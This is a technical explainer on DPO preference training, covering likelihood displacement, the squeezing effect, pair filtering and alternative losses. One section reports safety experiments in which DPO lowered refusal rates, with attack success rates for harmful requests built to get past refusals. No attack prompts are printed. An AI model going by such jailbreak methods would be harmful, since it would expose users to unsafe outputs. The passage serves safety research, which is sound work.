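For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length, the Allen Institute for AI took every chosen response from Qwen3 32B and every rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. In a test on a 7B checkpoint, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen responses lowered the average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2, far above the checkpoint, so a drop after SFT doesn't show that the chosen responses came from a model weaker than the one being trained.

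For the version that answers directly, the developers first tried to update the judge-based method they had used for Tülu 3. They brought in newer generators and replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table shows the average over nine benchmarks for a 7B checkpoint:

| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 51.9 |
| The older OLMo 2 dataset | 55.5 |
| Judged pairs, with newer generators and judge | 55.4 |
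| The same, with weak models always among the candidates | 56.3 |
| The same, also rejecting the lowest-scoring response | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, with no judge | 57.6 |
| Judged and size-based pairs together | 60.4 |

Better generators and a better judge brought no improvement until the developers deliberately made the rejected responses worse, which supports Geng and colleagues. The judged and size-based pairs worked equally well alone and better together, which suggests that the model learns partly different things from each. But over two-thirds of the combination's advantage over size-based pairs alone came from one benchmark, BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

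With size-based data, scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on competition mathematics were still rising at that point. The developers therefore tuned the number of pairs.

They also limited differences in length, one of the style cues that worry Curci and colleagues. In both kinds of data, the chosen response tended to be longer, by more than 500 tokens in a fifth of pairs. For chat prompts and multi-turn conversations, they kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This made the model's answers much shorter and lowered its mathematics scores immediately after DPO, but the 7B model had better results after reinforcement learning.

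## How can training on pairs make a model worse or less safe?

DPO's loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes much less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. Suppose the starting model gives both responses in a pair a log-probability of −10, and after some training the chosen response has −12 and the rejected one −20. The log-ratios are then −2 and −10, a gap of 8, so at $\beta=0.1$ the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.37. But compared with the starting model, the chosen response is now about 7 times less likely and the rejected one about 22,000 times less likely.

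Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement and measured it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses across a dataset. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same fall on held-out pairs, so it isn't limited to text the model has trained on.

Lowering the rejected response's probability is also an easier way to reduce the loss than raising the chosen one's. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Because the loss uses logarithms, halving the rejected response's probability to 0.05 reduces the loss exactly as much as doubling the chosen one's to 0.8. The rejected response's probability can keep halving indefinitely, but the chosen one's can't exceed 1.

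### Where the lost probability goes

A model's probabilities always sum to 1, so some other responses must become more likely. To find them, Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trained small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 pairs and tracked many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, even rephrasings of the chosen response became less likely. The probability went to whatever was already most likely. The total log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response rose from −113 to −63. They suggest this may be why some models start repeating phrases after DPO.

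Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, found a similar pattern when they trained Pythia 410M on Anthropic's dialogues. Average log-probabilities fell by 11.9 for chosen responses, 26.4 for rejected ones and 27.6 for unrelated ones, but rose by 5.9 for the model's most likely output. Both experiments used at least five passes through the data, which probably exaggerates the effect.

Whether displacement does harm depends on which responses gain. Razin and colleagues call it benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To study it in the simplest case, they used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with a single token as each response. They trained each model on one prompt at a time and averaged the largest fall over ten prompts:

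| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mainly "Yes", and another spelling of "no" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah", and other spellings of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
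| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", and other spellings of "sure" |

The probability went to harmless variants of the chosen token when the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, but much of it could go to tokens meaning the opposite when the two meant nearly the same thing.

### Pairs that are too similar

The reason lies in how a model scores tokens. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$, and holds another list, $W_z$, for each token $z$ in its vocabulary. The token's score is the inner product of the two lists. Training on a single-token pair moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, so the log-probability of any other token changes in proportion to

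$$\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle,$$

plus a term that is the same for every token.

In a simplified example, each token's list has only two numbers, the first for agreement and the second for emphasis. Yes is at (1, 0), No at (−1, 0) and Never at (−2, 1). One step in the direction from Never to No, which is (1, −1), changes the scores by +1 for Yes, −1 for No and −3 for Never. No gains on Never, as intended, but Yes gains on both. Starting probabilities of 85% for No, 10% for Yes and 5% for Never would become about 53%, 46% and 0.4%. No differs from Never partly in being less negative, so training the model to prefer No to Never also moves it towards Yes.

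For longer responses, Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* (2024) that displacement comes from pairs with a small edit distance, where few changes turn one text into the other. If two solutions to a sum differ in one digit, the words before that digit are identical, so their contributions to the gradient cancel. After the digit, the same words follow nearly the same text, but DPO pushes them to be more likely in the preferred solution and less likely in the rejected one.

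Razin and colleagues argue that similarity inside the model matters more than similarity of wording. Their theory treats the hidden embeddings as if training could adjust each one directly, and leads to a measure they call the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2.$$

Here $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position in the chosen response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. A higher score means that the two responses are more similar and, according to the theory, that the chosen response's probability will fall further.

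They tested this by sorting UltraFeedback pairs by score and training separate models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The probability of the chosen responses fell further in groups with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance predicted almost none of this change, so a pair of similar texts, such as a CLAIR revision and its original, is not necessarily a bad pair. The score depends on length, because embeddings of different responses usually have positive inner products and a longer rejected response adds more of them. The researchers therefore used a length-normalised version to filter pairs.

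### Rejected responses the model would hardly ever write

Ren and Sutherland identify another cause, which they call the squeezing effect. Consider a model choosing between four next tokens whose scores training can change independently. A step that pushes down one token lowers its score, and also raises every token's score in proportion to its current probability. The table shows the result of one large step:

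| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 75.2% | 28.9% |
| B | 30% | 20.6% | 58.5% |
| C | 9% | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| D | 1% | 0.05% | 1.1% |

Lowering the probability of D, which was already close to zero, moved a third of B's probability to A. When training instead lowers the probability of A, which the model often writes, every alternative becomes more likely.

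DPO also makes the chosen response more likely. If B and D were the chosen and rejected tokens after the same text, the two side effects would cancel exactly and B would become more likely. So this mechanism can't explain the single-token experiments, which depend on tokens sharing an embedding. But in longer responses, the chosen and rejected tokens follow different text once the two responses first differ, so the side effects no longer need to cancel.

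This is a reason to avoid off-policy rejected responses, since the policy usually assigns them lower probability than its own samples. The explanation fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that most of the benefit of weighting came from the rejected responses. It may also explain why Geng and colleagues harmed Tülu 3 8B by training it to prefer Qwen 72B's responses over Qwen 32B's, both of which were very different from its own.

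Ren and Sutherland tested the idea by including the rejected responses in the SFT data, which made them more likely before DPO began. The resulting model was slightly worse than the usual one before DPO, but after four passes of DPO it won 69% of comparisons with the usual model when ChatGPT judged and 60% when Claude did. When Mouiche and Bahi repeated this kind of SFT, it didn't stop displacement. The chosen responses still fell by 12.2, compared with 11.9 without it, although unrelated responses fell by 20.3 instead of 27.6. Tang and colleagues had also trained their policies to imitate both responses in every pair, and offline training still did worse than online training.

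### When the fall is harmless

Some decline is unavoidable. If responses come from the reference model, their average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

which is below zero as soon as the policy changes at all. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument from this identity that DPO must lower the probability of chosen responses. That follows if the chosen responses are typical of the reference model, as they roughly are when SFT has just taught it to imitate them. With on-policy pairs, the identity covers chosen and rejected responses together, so the chosen ones can still rise if the rejected ones fall further. For example, if a model moves from writing two answers equally often to writing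 the better one 80% of the time, the log-ratios are +0.47 and −0.92, and their average is negative although nothing has gone wrong.

A fall in the chosen response's probability is also harmless if the probability moves to other good answers, and an open question has many of them. Razin and colleagues think this displacement is often harmless in general instruction following, since DPO has worked well there. It is riskier in mathematics, where a small change can make a solution wrong. Pang and colleagues' method, for example, did much worse on GSM8K without the added loss term that keeps the chosen solutions likely. A developer can't tell whether a fall is harmful from the chosen response's log-probability alone, and has to read or score the trained model's outputs.

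### Teaching a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

Safety training offers a clear test, because it is easy to tell a refusal from compliance. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model answered every prompt twice, and a judge model marked which answers were refusals. A refusal always beat a non-refusal, and a small reward model, PairRM, broke ties. DPO on these pairs had the opposite of the intended effect:

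| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and they dropped by similar amounts on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal in favour of another, much as it had with Never and No. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals did the same damage.

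Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop in refusal rate and raised the rate above its starting point. Training on fewer pairs changes a model less, which wouldn't explain the increase. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more brought the drop back. Most of the pairs kept matched a refusal with a non-refusal, and a developer could find such pairs using the judge's labels alone.

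All of these pairs were on-policy, so sampling from the policy does not prevent displacement. Another dataset, made up of refusals and non-refusals written by many models and labelled by people, did not cause this harm. In this experiment, the contrast between the two responses mattered more than their source.

Training on pairs can also make a model refuse harmful requests less often when the pairs aren't about safety. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that DPO on general preferences from Chatbot Arena cut refusals of harmful requests by an average of 9.1 percentage points. The drop was 6.8 points for models that had seen safety data near the end of pretraining. People comparing chatbots may prefer the one that answers, so displacement need not be the cause.

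### Safety data from other models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared sources of safety data directly. They gave six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the same SFT, then trained each with DPO on 10,000 safety prompts, changing only how they built the pairs. As a test, they used 100 harmful requests designed to get past a model's refusals. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the attack success rate is the share that scored 5:

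| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2.5 7B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 16% | 3% | 29% | 14% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | 30% | 5% | 39% | 22% |
| Original dataset, labelled by people | Original dataset | 27% | 25% | 41% | 26% |
| Best from 6 similar-sized models | Worst from 6 similar-sized models | 26% | 17% | 40% | 28% |
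| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 56% | 52% | 66% | 54% |
| A larger open model's | The model's own | 50% | 62% | 68% | 55% |
| Original dataset's | The model's own | 64% | 56% | 68% | 57% |

The same choices barely affected general ability. When Wang and colleagues built pairs in these ways from UltraFeedback prompts, each model's average over five benchmarks stayed within about two points.

The large gap is between the first four rows and the last three, where the chosen response always came from the same source, without any check that it was safer. Within the first four, the model's own responses did best for all six models by GPT-4o's scores. On a simpler measure, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, the pool of 11 models did as well as or better than the model's own responses every time. GPT-4o's scores are probably the better guide, since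 an answer can be harmless without containing a refusal phrase. But the experiment is stronger evidence against always taking the chosen response from the same source than against using outside models.

Wang and colleagues think that models trained on the worst datasets learned to recognise which model wrote a response. Curci and colleagues suspected the same shortcut in single-generator pairs. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier separated chosen from rejected responses nearly perfectly. The safest models were trained on pairs that were moderately hard to separate.

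But their attempts to find the shortcut failed. The attack success rate was 51% when the original dataset's responses were chosen over Llama 2 7B's own. It was 49% after matching lengths, 60% after removing leftover formatting, and 53% after matching relevance. The squeezing effect doesn't explain the result well either, because the rejected responses came from the policy itself.

Later evidence mostly supports the finding that a model's own refusals are safer to train on, though nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried two kinds of chosen response for a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Bilibili, using the model's ordinary responses as the rejected ones. Human-written refusals, to which the model assigned very low probability, made it refuse too often and forget other skills. Refusals that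 the model generated itself, using a system prompt with an instruction to refuse, had neither side effect. The report gives no rates, and excessive refusal is the opposite of the failure that Wang and colleagues measured.

*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) describes how to build pairs with a clear contrast in safety from a model's own responses. The model answers each prompt eight times, and the developers discard prompts where the answers are all safe or all unsafe. For each remaining prompt, they pair the highest-scoring safe answer with the lowest-scoring unsafe one. This filtering would have removed the pairs that made the model less safe in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

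### Changing the data or changing the loss

Filtering can remove most of a safety dataset with little loss of safety. *DOG-DPO* (2026) treats each pair as a direction in the model's internal representation, selects pairs that point in varied directions, and recovers most of the safety benefit with 11.6% of the pairs. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), attacks on Qwen2.5 1.5B succeeded 24.0% of the time after training on 1,000 high-quality pairs, compared with 25.0% after training on 5,000 pairs from the full dataset.

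A developer can instead keep the pairs and change the loss. Three such changes directly target the chosen response's probability, and the example at the start of this section shows how they differ. In that example, the chosen response's log-ratio fell to −2, the rejected response's fell to −10, and DPO's loss fell by 0.32.

The first adds an imitation term, $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$. With $\alpha=1$, the fall in the chosen response's log-probability adds 2 to the loss, far more than the DPO term falls, so the total loss would rise and training would work against the change. Cho and colleagues warn that at this setting, with $\beta=0.1$, the imitation term's gradient on the chosen response's log-probability is at least ten times DPO's and can dominate training. Their warning doesn't apply to Pang and colleagues' version, which divides the term by the response's length. For a ten-token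 response, that version would add only 0.2, and the total loss would still fall.

DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues introduced with Smaug, adds a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its starting probability:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)-\lambda\max\big(0,-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\Big).$$

In the example, any $\lambda$ above 4 makes the loss higher than at the start. Once the chosen response's probability is above its starting value, DPOP is identical to DPO, so it does little to raise that probability further.

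Bounded-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, limits what training can gain by suppressing the rejected response. It replaces that response's probability under the policy with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x).$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the mixture cannot fall below half the reference probability, so the rejected side can contribute at most $\ln2\approx0.69$ to the gap. In the example, the gap becomes −1.3 and the loss rises from 0.69 to 0.76. Because of this limit, if the loss on a single pair never rises during training, the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability.

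Cho and colleagues compared the methods on IFEval, the test of precise instructions, and on GSM8K:

| Loss | IFEval, Qwen2.5 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with imitation term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO came first each time, but it led the next-best method by only about a point or less, and each setting was run only once, so the order could easily change.

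In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace the problem of both responses in a pair becoming less likely to DPO's KL penalty. For a response whose probability has changed by a factor $t$, the penalty is proportional to $t\log t$, which is lowest at $t=1/e\approx0.37$ rather than at $t=1$. This does no harm when the penalty covers all possible responses, because some probabilities must rise if others fall. But they prove that DPO's loss would be the same if the penalty covered only the responses in the dataset, and then the best policy can cut both responses to 37% or less of their original probability. Their alternative loss uses $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t=1$, and it performed about as well as DPO.

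Mouiche and Bahi's Gate-DPO pushes down less hard on a rejected response once it is already unlikely. In their tests on Pythia 410M, this turned the 11.9 fall in the chosen response into a rise of about 1.2, and cut the fall in unrelated responses from 27.6 to between 1.4 and 3.9. Cal-DPO, an older method that ties the implicit rewards to fixed targets, did nearly as well: the chosen response rose by 1.0 and unrelated responses fell by 3.0. IPO, which stops widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses once it reaches a set target, left the chosen response only 1.0 lower.

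Where the two kinds of remedy have been compared directly, changing the data has helped more than changing the loss. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding an imitation term to the loss also prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised refusals further. An altered loss can keep a refusal likely, but it can't add the contrast that is missing when both responses in a pair are refusals. Keeping the chosen response likely also doesn't prevent every kind of harm. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), an imitation term largely stopped the fall in that likelihood, but the model still lost ability on some tasks.

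Filtering out hard pairs also discards any useful information they carry. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping these pairs and changes how training uses them. On UltraFeedback, its method did better for Llama 3 8B than DPOP or DPO with an imitation term. In general preference data like this, two responses of similar quality may still differ in many useful ways, whereas a second refusal in a pair adds very little for a model learning when to refuse.
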